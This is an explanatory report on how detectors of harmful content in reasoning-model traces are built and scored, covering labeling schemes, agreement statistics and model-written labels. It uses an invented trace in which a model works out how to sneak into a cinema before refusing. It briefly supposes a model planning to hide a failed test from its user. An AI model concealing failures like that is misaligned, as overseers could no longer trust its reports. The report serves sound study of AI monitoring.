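# Monitoring reasoning traces for harmful content: detection methods and their validation

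## Harmful content in a reasoning trace, and how a detector is scored

A reasoning model is a language model that writes intermediate text before it answers. In this text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, the model restates the request, tries approaches, checks intermediate results and discards what turns out to be wrong. Developers train models to do this because it improves results in mathematics, programming and other work with many steps. Traces are long, and some exceed 3,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes), while answers in ordinary question-and-answer test sets stay under about 500.

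A reasoning trace can contain dangerous instructions even when the final answer is a refusal. Developers and researchers look for such text in several ways. Some prompt a general-purpose language model to act as a judge. Others train a guard model, a classifier that separates safe text from unsafe, or a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activations instead of its words. To evaluate any of these detectors, researchers compare its verdicts with reference labels, which they treat as correct. Often a few experts wrote those labels for a few hundred items. The reported accuracy therefore depends on what the researchers counted as one item and what they agreed to call harmful, both of which they settled before the detector ran.

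*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark with separate safety labels for prompts, traces and answers. In one example, a user asks how to get a self-defence spray past airport security. The model's trace goes through ways of concealing the can, but the model then refuses in its answer. The benchmark labels the prompt and trace unsafe and the answer safe. Over the whole benchmark, 46% of traces and 45% of answers are unsafe. These totals do not show how often the two labels differ within one output, because unsafe traces with safe answers offset safe traces with unsafe answers.

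Why would a model write out a method and then decline to give it? Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Shield*, start from the order of writing. The model produces a trace from the request Q, and then an answer from the request and the trace together:

$$P(\text{answer}\mid Q)=\sum_{\text{trace}} P(\text{answer}\mid \text{trace},Q)\,P(\text{trace}\mid Q)$$

Li and colleagues argue that an unsafe trace makes an unsafe answer more likely, but that the model can still reconsider near the end and refuse. They add that developers mostly reward the correctness and safety of the final answer, so the trace is under much less pressure to be safe. The equation is only the law of total probability and does not show how strongly the trace and answer are linked. The training argument is plausible, but they infer it from developers' technical reports and do not test it.

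### Who can read the trace

Anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published, gets the whole trace. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI asks firms that host its open-weight models to return the raw trace unless the customer opts out. OpenAI does not offer the raw trace for the models it hosts itself.

Closed services mostly withhold the raw reasoning trace. In September 2024 the software developer Willison objected, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, that ChatGPT displayed some details of o1's reasoning but not the raw tokens. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives safety as the reason for showing users only a summary of the reasoning from the later o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, but the Claude 4 models return a summary,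 according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026). Anthropic's developer documentation for Claude, *Thinking*, states that no setting returns the raw text. A different model writes the summary, and recent Claude models return an empty field by default. Li and colleagues wrote in 2025 that almost all providers expose full traces to users, but OpenAI was already an exception, and Anthropic's current models now are too.

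This limits who can check a detector. A provider can run one on its own models' raw traces, but outsiders can do so only with open-weight models or with traces they collected from a closed service while it still showed them. An outsider who runs a detector on a summary is testing it on text that another model wrote. Hiding the trace also changes how harm can occur, because a dangerous passage then reaches the user only if it leaks into the summary or the answer, while with an open-weight model the user sees it immediately.

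### Harmful text, harmful answer, harmful aim

Studies of "unsafe reasoning" ask at least three different questions, and a detector can do well on one while failing the others.

In the airport case, the text of the trace is harmful because somebody who read only the trace would learn ways to hide the can. The answer is not harmful. Nothing in the case suggests that the model is pursuing an aim that it should not have, since the user supplied the aim and the model worked on it for a while and stopped.

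In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) label each final answer as refusal or compliance but do not label the trace for safety. They show that a probe can predict the outcome fairly well from the first token of the trace. A detector with a perfect score on that task could still miss every dangerous passage in a trace that ends in refusal. The wording of a trace also does not reliably show whether the answer will be a refusal. In traces that swing between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance, Ri and colleagues found that about 74% of the swings came when the answer was already almost settled.

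Harmful aims are even more distinct from harmful content. A model that plans to hide a failed test from its user may write a trace with no dangerous instructions, and a content detector would be correct not to flag it. Li and colleagues exclude goal misalignment and tool misuse because both need other risk categories and other tests. From here on, monitoring a trace for harmful content means checking whether the text itself is harmful.

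### What gets a label

Suppose a user asks how to see a film at the cinema without paying. The model writes the eight invented sentences below, then declines and recommends a cheaper showing.

1. The user wants to see a film without buying a ticket, perhaps as a dare.
2. This is illegal.
3. I should refuse, but I will work out how it could be done anyway.
4. There are two parts to it: finding a door and getting someone to open it.
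5. The side exits of a cinema open from the inside.
6. A friend who has a ticket could open one after the film has started.
7. No, the cinema would lose money and the user could be fined.
8. I will decline and suggest a cheap afternoon showing.

The coarsest unit is the whole trace, which gets one label for all eight sentences. An annotator who has to choose between safe and unsafe will probably choose unsafe, because of sentences 5 and 6. Li and colleagues use three grades: 0 for safe, 0.5 for a trace that gives partial or conceptual information without the details needed to act on it, and 1 for actionable detail. Most people would say that a side door and a friend are enough to act on, but an annotator could reasonably choose 0.5. The refusal at the end does not lower the grade to 0, because a 0 requires that the trace pose no risk of misuse. A trace can also get a topic label. Li and colleagues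 have ten topics, including violence, cybersecurity and economic harm, and the cinema trace would fit under economic harm. Neither the grade nor the topic identifies which part of the trace is harmful.

Sentence-level labels can record a sentence's role in the reasoning rather than its danger. *HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives every sentence one of 16 roles according to what it does to move the model towards or away from compliance. Ten roles are grouped as harmful, three as safety-preserving and three as neutral. By these definitions, sentence 1 is intent assessment, which is neutral. Sentence 3 (refusal suppression), sentence 4 (task decomposition) and sentences 5 and 6 (supplying domain knowledge) are in the harmful group. Sentence 7 (risk acknowledgement) and sentence 8 (a safe alternative) are safety-preserving.

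Sentence 2 is hard to label, and Kakkar and colleagues use almost the same sentence to explain why context matters. They treat "this is illegal" as risk acknowledgement, a safety-preserving role, if a refusal follows, and as performative safety, a harmful role in which the model gives a disclaimer and then complies, if harmful compliance follows. In the cinema trace both follow, first the method and then the refusal, so two careful annotators could disagree about whether the sentence counts as harmful at all. A detector that judges sentences one at a time cannot apply the rule, and neither can a detector that runs while the model is still writing, because at sentence 2 the rest of the trace does not exist yet.

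Sentence 3 contains nothing a reader could use. Its role is harmful because it helps the model get past a refusal, which has more to do with the coming answer than with the danger of the text. An annotator who asks only whether a sentence contains something a reader could use would mark sentences 5 and 6. The trace therefore has two, four or five harmful sentences, depending on the labeling scheme and on how the annotator labels sentence 2.

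A harmful span is a continuous stretch of the trace, from a phrase to several sentences, that an annotator marks as harmful. Here it would most naturally cover sentences 5 and 6, though an annotator could start it at sentence 4, where the plan takes shape. Wu and colleagues accept a passage as evidence for a label only if it is an exact, unbroken quotation from the text. Token-level labels are finer, marking each word or word fragment as inside or outside the harmful passage, and some detectors output a verdict at every token.

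The units can also give conflicting results on real data. Kakkar and colleagues found seven prompts on which two models received different overall grades. In two of them, the model with the safer grade had the larger share of harmful sentences (62.5% against 41.7% in one case). Seven prompts are far too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that an overall grade can't replace a count of harmful sentences.

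### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose a detector flags sentences 2, 5 and 6 of the cinema trace. The reference labels follow the role scheme, with sentence 2 labelled as risk acknowledgement, so sentences 3 to 6 are harmful. The detector has two hits (5 and 6), one false alarm (2) and two misses (3 and 4), and it correctly leaves the other three sentences unflagged.

Precision is the share of flagged items that the reference labels call harmful: 2 of 3, or 0.67. Recall is the share of harmful items that the detector flags: 2 of 4, or 0.50. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags by mistake: 1 of 4, or 0.25. F1 combines precision and recall in their harmonic mean, which stays low if either one is low:

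$$F1=\frac{2\times \text{precision}\times \text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}=\frac{2\times 0.67\times 0.50}{0.67+0.50}=0.57$$

The next table keeps the detector's three flags exactly as they are and changes only the reference labels.

| Reference labels | Harmful sentences | Precision | Recall | F1 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detail that a reader could use | 5, 6 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.17 |
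| Roles, sentence 2 as risk acknowledgement | 3 to 6 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Roles, sentence 2 as performative safety | 2 to 6 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.00 |

Changing one disputed label out of eight raises precision from 0.67 to 1.00. A single sentence matters less in a larger set, but if annotators share a habit for settling such cases, they will shift the score in the same direction every time, and more data labeled the same way will not correct that. Scoring the whole trace as one unit would avoid the dispute, because the trace is unsafe and the detector flags something in it, which counts as one hit out of one.

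Macro-F1, used for schemes with more than two labels, is the average of the F1 scores for each label, weighted equally. In the example, sentence 2 is again labeled as risk acknowledgement, and the detector sorts all eight sentences into the three groups. It calls 2, 5 and 6 harmful, 4 neutral, and 1, 3, 7 and 8 safety-preserving. F1 is 0.57 for the harmful group, 0.57 for the safety-preserving group and 0 for the neutral group, whose only true member is sentence 1. Macro-F1 is then 0.38, although the detector placed half of the sentences correctly, because the neutral group, with one sentence, counts as much as the harmful group, with four.

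Kakkar and colleagues labelled 56,931 sentences, of which 22,310 are domain knowledge and 296 are refusal suppression. Each role contributes one sixteenth of the macro-F1 regardless of its size, so a detector cannot score well by recognising only the common roles. The score also depends heavily on the labels of a few hundred rare sentences, which are often hard to label.

Requiring a detector to match a span exactly would be too strict, so researchers count overlapping tokens. Wu and colleagues ignore token order and divide twice the number of tokens shared by the detector's passage and the reference passage by the sum of the two passages' lengths. They then average this score, called token F1, over all items. Suppose the reference span is sentences 5 and 6, which total 24 words, and the detector returns only the 14 words of sentence 6. All 14 words are correct, but they cover only 58% of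 the reference span. Counting words as tokens, the token F1 is 28 divided by 38, or 0.74.

Precision, unlike the false positive rate, also depends on prevalence, the share of all items that are harmful. If the detector keeps its recall of 0.50 and false positive rate of 0.25 but is given 4 harmful and 80 harmless sentences instead of 4 of each, it still gets 2 hits but now raises 20 false alarms, and its precision falls from 0.67 to 0.09. Nearly half of the traces in Wu and colleagues' benchmark are unsafe, so a precision measured there would not hold for traffic in which one trace in a thousand is unsafe.

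## Traces labelled by human experts

Reading a reasoning trace closely takes much longer than reading an answer, so researchers often leave most of the labelling to language models. Li and colleagues instead had three experts label every trace in their test data.

The experts labelled data in two rounds. The first was a pilot to compare how well existing guard models do on answers and on traces. Li and colleagues gave questions from four public safety datasets to four commercial models and kept 800 answers and 800 traces, about half of them unsafe. The three experts labelled each item, and the majority decided. The second round was for the test set, ReasoningShield-Test, which has 2,200 traces from the same four models and four open-weight ones. Agreement between the experts (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.72 in the pilot and 0.75 in the test set.

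One of the experts has more than ten years of research in AI safety and helped to draw up national rules for generative AI. The other two have more than two years each. Their manual gave examples for the three safety levels: step-by-step instructions for making an explosive device are harmful, the chemical composition of explosives is potentially harmful, and neutral reasoning is safe. Before the pilot they practised on 50 other samples, starting with a kappa of 0.71 and discussing their disagreements until it reached 0.80. On the pilot it was 0.72. The discussion may have resolved those 50 cases without producing a shared rule for labelling new ones, although 50 samples are too few to be confident about a difference of this size.

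The manual also defines potentially harmful reasoning as implying risky content "without clear denial", an exception that is missing from the definition in the body of the paper. Li and colleagues also prompt their own guard model to disregard whether the reasoning model recognised the danger. If a trace gives partial information about a crime and then refuses, an expert who read the manual literally could grade it 0, while one who followed the paper's definition would have to grade it 0.5.

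The experts graded only the danger, so the kappa values don't cover the ten risk categories. Li and colleagues mostly assigned these by using rules to map the categories of two source datasets onto their own, and a language model to sort the questions from two others.

| Source of the questions | Traces | Harmful | Potentially harmful | Safe | Unsafe share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench | 452 | 164 | 89 | 199 | 56% |
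| SALAD-Bench | 544 | 210 | 77 | 257 | 53% |
| BeaverTails | 560 | 119 | 91 | 350 | 38% |
| JailbreakBench | 444 | 135 | 63 | 246 | 45% |
| TruthfulQA | 200 | 0 | 14 | 186 | 7% |
| All | 2,200 | 628 | 334 | 1,238 | 44% |

The unsafe share counts both harmful and potentially harmful traces, as Li and colleagues do when they score detectors. The first four sources contain mostly risky requests. TruthfulQA contains questions that people often answer with a misconception, and only 14 of its 200 traces are unsafe.

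### Agreement above chance

Annotators who labelled at random would still agree some of the time. Kappa subtracts that share. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, describes Fleiss' kappa as the version for more than two annotators. It starts with one item. If *n* annotators label item *i*, and $n_{ij}$ of them choose label *j*, the share of annotator pairs who agree on that item is

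$$P_i=\frac{\sum_j n_{ij}(n_{ij}-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

With three annotators this is 1 when all agree and 1/3 when they split two to one, because only one of the three possible pairs agrees. The average of $P_i$ over all items is the raw agreement, $\bar P$. For the chance term, let $p_j$ be the share of all votes that went to label *j*. Two annotators who drew labels at random in those proportions would both draw *j* with probability $p_j^2$, so

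$$P_e=\sum_j p_j^2,\qquad \kappa=\frac{\bar P-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

The denominator is the most that anyone could gain over chance, and kappa is the fraction of it that the annotators achieved.

Suppose three experts label ten traces safe or unsafe. They agree that four are unsafe and four are safe, and they split two to one on the other two, once for unsafe and once for safe. Raw agreement is (8 × 1 + 2 × 1/3) / 10, or 0.87. Half of the 30 votes are for unsafe, so chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50, and kappa is 0.37 / 0.50 = 0.73.

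Now suppose the experts agree that one trace is unsafe and seven are safe, and split on two as before. Raw agreement is still 0.87. But only 6 of the 30 votes are now for unsafe, so chance agreement rises to 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68, and kappa falls to 0.19 / 0.32 = 0.58.

The experts disagree equally often in both sets. A reader who saw only the two kappas would probably conclude that the second team was less careful or had a worse manual. Li and colleagues call their 0.72 and 0.75 "substantial", following a common scale that labels ranges of kappa. James points out that not all researchers accept those thresholds, and cites a review by Klie and colleagues which found that many dataset papers report kappa without accounting for class imbalance.

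In ReasoningShield-Test, 44% of traces are unsafe, which is close to the even split at which a given raw agreement yields the highest kappa. The pooled kappa could hide large differences between sources. For example, if pairs of experts agreed on 95% of the TruthfulQA traces and 7% of their votes were "unsafe", kappa for that source would be only 0.62.

### Rare harms and Gwet's AC1

Some authors treat the fall in kappa as a defect of the measure and use Gwet's AC1 alongside it or in its place. *LiveMedBench* (2026), a medical benchmark, uses AC1 for this reason. AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different chance term. With *Q* labels it is

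$$P_e=\frac{1}{Q-1}\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)$$

For two labels, this chance term is 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of votes for unsafe. It shrinks as one label comes to dominate, whereas kappa's chance term grows. The idea has some merit. Three experts who call an ordinary arithmetic trace safe have not agreed by luck, and it seems wrong to discount their agreement just because most other traces were safe too.

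| | Balanced set | Mostly safe set |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimously unsafe / unanimously safe / split | 4 / 4 / 2 | 1 / 7 / 2 |
| Raw agreement | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Agreement on unsafe votes | 0.87 | 0.67 |

The last row covers only unsafe votes and shows how likely a second expert was to call a trace unsafe if one expert had. In the balanced set, experts cast 15 unsafe votes, and each can be compared with two colleagues' votes. They match in 26 of 30 comparisons, against 8 of 12 in the mostly safe set. Agreement about harm is worse in the mostly safe set because the two disputed traces make up a larger share of the few traces that any expert called unsafe. Kappa correctly falls from the first set to the second in this case, while AC1 rises.

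In an extreme case, two annotators label 100 traces, and one calls them all safe while the other marks two as unsafe. They agree on 98 traces, and AC1 is 0.98, but Cohen's kappa, the version for two annotators, is exactly 0. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms reported on social media, contains subsets like this, in which one annotator always chose the dominant label. It attributes the kappa of 0.000 to the imbalance and relies on AC1 and raw agreement. That may be reasonable if the dominant label is the one of interest, but it would be a mistake in a search for rare harmful traces, because the two annotators in the example did not agree on any harmful trace.

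Agreement measures can differ widely on the same data. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), two coders labelled 1,482 social media posts with ten yes-or-no codes, several of them very rare. Averaged over the codes, raw agreement was 94.9%, AC1 was 0.93 and kappa was about 0.51. The study treats AC1 as the better measure for rare codes, but it also reports agreement on the positive label, which readers most need when positives are few. Li and colleagues report neither AC1 nor positive agreement. This matters less on their nearly balanced set, but the same three experts could have a much lower kappa on ordinary traffic even if they were just as consistent.

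### Outvoted experts and dropped traces

Each label is the majority vote of three experts, so the test set treats a 2–1 decision the same as a 3–0 decision. The kappa allows a rough estimate of how many of the 2,200 labels had a dissenter, if the votes fell on the three levels in about the same proportions as the final labels. Chance agreement is then 0.42, and a kappa of 0.75 implies that pairs of experts agreed about 86% of the time. Only one of the three pairs agrees in a 2–1 split, so about 22% of the traces, or nearly 480, must have split. If the kappa refers only to safe versus unsafe, the estimate is 18%, or about 400.

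On this estimate, an average expert matched the final label on about 93% of the traces, and even that is generous because each expert's own vote helped to decide the label. A detector that scores in the low nineties may be making real errors, or it may be agreeing with the outvoted expert. A reader would need separate results for unanimous and split traces to tell which. If the outvoted expert was usually the most experienced of the three, or always the one with the strictest view of partial information, the vote also discards useful information. James argues more generally that disagreement between annotators is not merely noise.

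The estimate assumes that kappa was computed from independent votes, which is not certain. In their appendix, Li and colleagues write that experts labelled independently, that voting and group discussion resolved the ambiguous cases, and that they computed kappa afterwards "using the final consensus labels". This can't be literally true, because with one consensus label per trace there is no disagreement to measure. They may have used the original votes on the traces they kept, or votes that experts had revised after discussion. Either would probably make agreement look higher than it was when the experts first read the traces.

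*GuardTrace-VL* (2025), which covers models that reason about images as well as text, has a similar problem. It also used three experts, three levels and a practice round of 50 samples. It reports a kappa of 0.74 for a subset of items whose initial votes had split 1:1:1. No two experts initially agreed on any of these items, which gives a kappa of −0.5, so the 0.74 must describe a later round of labels.

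Li and colleagues also removed traces on which no two experts agreed, meaning that one expert labelled the trace safe, one potentially harmful and one harmful. They don't report how many traces they removed for this reason in their description of the annotation. If these were 5% of the traces the experts read, putting them back would lower a three-level kappa from 0.75 to about 0.68.

Removing the traces with a three-way split also affects detector scores. Li and colleagues count "potentially harmful" as unsafe when they compare detectors, so two of the three experts put each of these traces on the unsafe side, and all of them would have entered the test as unsafe. Because these are the unsafe traces on which experts agreed least, a detector would presumably miss more of them than of the others. Leaving them out therefore makes measured recall higher than it would be in deployment, where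 the detector has to classify disputed traces too.

Easy items can inflate a result. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a study of whether a model's chain of thought affects its answer, used a language model as a judge. In a pilot, the judge agreed with a human annotator on 91% of the items from one benchmark, but there were only 23 of these, all from an easy group, and the figure did not hold in the larger sample.

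Removing traces whose labels experts dispute makes detectors easier to compare, because a detector's "error" means little when experts cannot agree on the right label. But the remaining traces are a poor basis for estimating how often a detector will be wrong in use. Keeping the disputed traces and reporting results on them separately would serve both purposes.

### Where a harmful span begins and ends

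Two experts can agree that a trace is harmful, and why, and still mark different words. Suppose that in the cinema trace, Ana marks sentences 5 and 6 (24 words), Ben marks sentences 4 to 6 (39 words), and Carl marks only sentence 6 (14 words).

The strictest comparison counts only identical spans, and by that standard the three agree on nothing. A softer one is intersection over union (IoU, also called the Jaccard index), the number of words both people marked divided by the number that at least one of them marked:

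$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The overlap is 24/39 = 0.62 for Ana and Ben, 14/24 = 0.58 for Ana and Carl, and 14/39 = 0.36 for Ben and Carl. If an overlap of 0.5 counts as a match, Ana's marks match both Ben's and Carl's, but Ben's and Carl's do not match each other. Whether a detector's span counts as correct can therefore depend on whose marks serve as the reference.

Overlap scores do not correct for chance agreement. One way to correct for it is to compute kappa with each word as an item. Ana and Ben agree on 77 of the 92 words in the cinema trace, and their kappa is 0.65. If the same two marked passages were in a trace of 3,000 words, Ana and Ben would agree on 99.5% of the words and their kappa would be 0.76, almost the same as their token F1. The correction makes almost no difference in long traces because two short passages placed at random would hardly ever overlap.

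Word-level kappa also treats each word separately, although people mark passages. Two other measures account for this. Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and researchers can choose how to measure the distance between two marked sets. James also describes gamma, which finds the best pairing of the passages that different annotators marked, then counts differences in position and label, corrected for chance. There is no standard scale for judging whether a gamma or span F1 value is good. James recommends comparing such scores only with others from a similar task.

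Most experience with marking harmful spans comes from social media. HateXplain, released in 2021, labels each post as hateful, offensive or normal, identifies the group it targets, and marks the words that justify the label. The Toxic Spans data, made for the SemEval-2021 competition, mark toxic passages character by character. *A Position Paper on Toxic Reasoning* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026) uses examples from these data to show how unclear the boundaries can be. In a comment that calls someone a "paid liberal hack" and adds a remark about stupidity, the annotators marked only the word "stupidity", but Schouten and colleagues point out that the comment would still be toxic without it.

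They attribute the difficulty to how a text does harm. If an insult lies in one word, the span is obvious. If the harm lies in what a sentence asserts, nearly every word contributes to it. If a remark is harmful only as a reply to an earlier one, it is unclear whether the span should include both. Harmful passages in reasoning traces are mostly of the last two kinds. For example, a reader cannot understand "A friend who has a ticket could open one" without the sentence about side exits. Annotators will probably find such passages harder to delimit than slurs.

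Measured agreement on spans is moderate even for short posts. The annotators of *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), a set of toxic posts, reached an alpha of 0.56 on whether a post was toxic and 0.55 on the spans. They marked either individual words or the whole sentence, which leaves less room for disagreement about boundaries than letting them choose any span. *From Triage to Impact* (2026), a Persian hate-speech benchmark, instructed annotators to select the shortest passage that supports the label. Their passages overlapped with a Jaccard score of 73.2%, and their kappa on the first, coarse label was 0.743. These two scores are not directly comparable because only kappa is corrected for chance.

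*REMEDy* (Piano, Battistin and colleagues, 2026) labels spans in 6,011 chatbot prompts, about half of them unsafe. Annotators had to select the whole expression, such as "steal from a church" rather than just "steal", and could mark "church" separately inside it as the target. They labelled the first 1,000 prompts by hand. A language model drafted the spans for the rest, and people corrected wrong labels and deleted superfluous spans. About 12% of the prompts in the final set are paraphrases that a model wrote to fill out rare categories.

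The two conventions affect the results when Piano and colleagues test REMEDy-trained models on HateXplain, where the marked spans are often a single word. One of these models, built on Llama 3.1 8B, finds 70% of the spans if a match requires an IoU of 0.5, and 95% if it requires 0.1. Piano and colleagues conclude that the model locates the harm but marks it more broadly than the annotators did. This is plausible, but a threshold of 0.1 is very lenient, since a 30-word passage would count as finding a three-word span inside it.

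Piano and colleagues do not report how well two people agree on the boundaries in REMEDy, but they asked seven people to rate a model's extracted spans for 100 malicious prompts. Pairs of raters gave the same score 85.7% of the time on whether the spans justified the verdict, and 69.6% of the time on whether any were spurious, the question closest to boundaries. These percentages are not corrected for chance. On the first question, the average score was 2.89 out of 3, so nearly all ratings were 3. If all scores were 2 or 3, chance alone would produce about 80% agreement, and kappa would be about 0.27.

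There appears to be no published measurement of how well humans agree on harmful spans in reasoning traces. Several studies came close. Li and colleagues' annotation tool could label segments, but they report agreement only for whole traces. In a separate check of 120 risky traces, their reviewers decided whether a model's explanation named at least one genuinely risky element, which didn't require marking where the risky passage began or ended. Wu and colleagues had people re-annotate 1,000 items and copy out the evidence word for word, but their kappa of 0.84 measures agreement between people's labels and the benchmark's labels. Kakkar and colleagues had annotators label ready-made sentences. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.67 for 84 spans of reasoning traces, but its annotators were given the spans and labelled the reasoning step each one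 performed. It is therefore not yet known whether a second expert would score higher than a detector with a token F1 of 0.6 on harmful passages in traces.

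## Labels written by language models and checked against people

Three experts read every trace in the ReasoningShield test set, but Li and colleagues had language models do most of the reading for the training set, which is three times as large. Two later datasets, HarmThoughts and TRACE, also get nearly all their labels from models. All three teams compared the models' labels with people's, but in different ways, and some of the comparisons provide much weaker evidence than others.

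### Three models vote on a trace

The ReasoningShield training set has 7,000 traces from four open-weight models. The questions for 5,936 of them come from two safety datasets, and those for the other 1,064 come from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. Li and colleagues added the Alpaca questions so that their detector would not learn to flag too much.

Qwen2.5-72B, Mistral Small 3.1 and Gemma 3 27B each graded every trace. The prompt told them to work out the intent of the question, go through the trace sentence by sentence, write an explanation and then give a grade of 0, 0.5 or 1. It also warned them that a harmful passage can be hidden in harmless text.

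The majority grade became the label. The models agreed unanimously on 4,358 traces and split on 2,642, or 38%. Experts graded only the traces that received three different grades. Qwen2.5-72B then screened the results for quality, but it was instructed to look for repetition, garbled text and bad formatting and to ignore the substance, so this step could not catch a wrong grade.

Li and colleagues validated the vote by running it on the pilot set, which the experts had already labelled. The vote matched the experts' majority on 92.3% of items, with a precision of 93.7% and a recall of 92.4%. An average expert, estimated in the same way as for the test set, matched the majority on roughly 93% of pilot items, so the three models together did about as well as one expert.

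It is less clear how far this carries over to the training set, because the pilot traces came from four commercial models and the training traces came from open-weight ones. Half of the pilot items are answers, and Li and colleagues do not specify whether the 92.3% includes them. On the later test set, each of the three labelling models worked alone with the structured prompt. Their F1 scores on traces from the same four commercial models were 82.5% (Qwen), 71.5% (Mistral) and 51.3% (Gemma), while their vote on the pilot set scored 93.0%. A vote can score higher than all its members if they make different mistakes, and F1 also depends on prevalence, but a lead of ten points over the best member is surprising. A separate figure for the pilot traces would show whether the lead arises because answers are easier to label. On open-weight traces, the same models scored 89.0%, 82.8% and 73.7%, which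 is more reassuring for the training labels.

At least two of the three models gave the same grade in 97.25% of pilot cases, and Li and colleagues conclude that majority voting cuts the human work to about 3%. Much of that agreement would be expected by chance, because at least two of three labellers would agree 81% of the time even if they drew grades at random with probabilities of 40%, 20% and 40%.

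The bigger problem is that experts review only the traces on which the models reach no majority. The vote was wrong on 7.7% of the pilot items. Even if that figure counts every item without a majority as an error, at least two models agreed on a verdict that the experts rejected on about 5% of items. At that rate, about 350 of the 7,000 training labels would be wrong and never reviewed by an expert. Most of these errors are probably in labels from split votes. If unanimous labels were 98% correct and the pilot votes split as often as the training votes, the labels from split votes would be only 83% correct. Li and colleagues do not report accuracy separately for the two groups.

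These errors do limited damage because the labels are used only to train a detector. Experts alone labelled the test set, so if the detector learned to repeat the three models' errors, its test score would be lower.

### Claude labels 56,931 sentences

Kakkar and colleagues built HarmThoughts from the 4,358 traces to which those three models had all given the same grade. They kept the 2,017 graded harmful or potentially harmful and sampled 1,018 of them. HarmThoughts therefore excludes traces that the models graded differently or all graded safe.

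Kakkar and colleagues derived the 16 sentence roles from a close reading of 691 sentences in 13 traces, merged roles that overlapped, and wrote rules for pairs that people confuse. For example, to tell task decomposition from supplying domain knowledge, an annotator imagines deleting the sentence. If the reader would lose a piece of knowledge, the label is domain knowledge, and if only the outline would suffer, the label is task decomposition. To tell refusal suppression from risk acknowledgement, the annotator looks for a word such as "but" that marks a turn from the danger towards compliance.

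Twelve candidates took a screening test, and the eight who scored above 60% became annotators. The test used isolated sentences, although some roles depend on what comes later in the trace. One group of four annotators then labelled 359 sentences from seven traces, with a kappa of 0.74, and the other four labelled 332 sentences from six traces, with a kappa of 0.80. Assuming the roles were about as common in these traces as in the whole dataset, pairs of annotators agreed on roughly 79% and 84% of sentences, which is high for a choice among 16 roles. Annotators and authors then discussed the disagreements, revised the definitions and decided each label by majority.

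These two sets total 691 sentences from 13 traces, the same numbers as in the reading that produced the roles, so they are almost certainly the same traces. The prompt for the next stage also contains 13 human-labelled traces as examples. Every sentence with a human label appears to have been used to define the roles, measure agreement and instruct the model, leaving none to test it.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 then labelled all 56,931 sentences. According to the prompt template, it received the question and a numbered list of the trace's sentences, and returned one code per sentence with no explanation. The run cost $22.38.

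The appendix prints five of the 13 examples, and their quality is uneven. One item numbered as a single sentence is a paragraph of about 30 sentences. It has only one label, although parts of it explain how to avoid getting caught, which the scheme treats as a separate role. In a trace about infecting someone with a sexually transmitted disease, the remark that such diseases can be serious is labeled as supplying harmful knowledge. The prompt also says that an opening sentence is always intent assessment unless the model speaks as the wrongdoer, in which case it is persona adoption. But one example opens with the model writing that it wants to get photos off someone else's phone without their knowledge, and this is labeled intent assessment. These problems matter more than they would in a larger dataset because Claude had only 13 examples to learn from.

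At the rates in the full dataset, 691 sentences would include about four of refusal suppression and five of persona adoption. The two kappas therefore mostly measure how well people agree on the common roles. Neither of these rare roles appears in the five printed examples.

### Matching totals without matching labels

Kakkar and colleagues validate Claude's labels by comparing how often each role occurs in the human-labelled sample and in the full dataset. They find a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.035 bits and take this as a sign of "strong annotation consistency". For two distributions *P* and *Q*, with *M* halfway between them, the divergence is

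$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_j P_j\log_2\frac{P_j}{M_j}+\frac{1}{2}\sum_j Q_j\log_2\frac{Q_j}{M_j},\qquad M_j=\frac{P_j+Q_j}{2}$$

The measure is 0 when every label has the same share in both sets of labels, and 1 when the sets have no label in common. It depends only on these shares, not on which sentence received which label.

Suppose people label 100 sentences and call 50 of them harmful. The table shows three models that label the same 100 sentences.

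| Model's labels | Called harmful | Divergence (bits) | Agreement with people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right on 25 harmful and 25 harmless sentences | 50 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| Wrong on every sentence | 50 | 0 | 0% | −1 |
| Right on all 50 harmful sentences, plus 21 false alarms | 71 | 0.034 | 79% | 0.58 |

The first model does no better than chance, but its totals match perfectly. The third is by far the most useful and has the worst divergence. With two labels, a divergence of 0.035 bits is about the difference between calling 50% of sentences harmful and calling 71% harmful. With 16 labels, the difference can spread over many roles, but 0.035 bits is not as small as it looks.

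In HarmThoughts the comparison is even weaker, because the two distributions describe different sentences. If the 691 sentences were independent random draws from the full dataset, chance would produce a divergence of roughly 0.004 bits. But they come from only 13 traces, and sentences within a trace resemble each other, so chance could produce much more. The 0.035 could therefore reflect either a difference between Claude and people or just 13 slightly unusual traces. Claude had also seen the human labels in its prompt and may have picked up their proportions.

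Neither the paper nor its appendices report how often Claude and people gave the same sentence the same label. They compare Claude's labels for individual sentences only with those of other models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, also given examples, chose Claude's label for 70% of sentences. Kakkar and colleagues count the other 30% as Gemini's mistakes, but some may be Claude's.

Kakkar and colleagues also argue that the roles correspond to distinct directions in the models' activations, and offer this as independent evidence that the categories are separable. But they computed those directions from Claude's labels. The result suggests that Claude labelled consistently enough to pick out real differences between sentences, though a labeller that consistently misunderstood a role could also produce a distinct direction.

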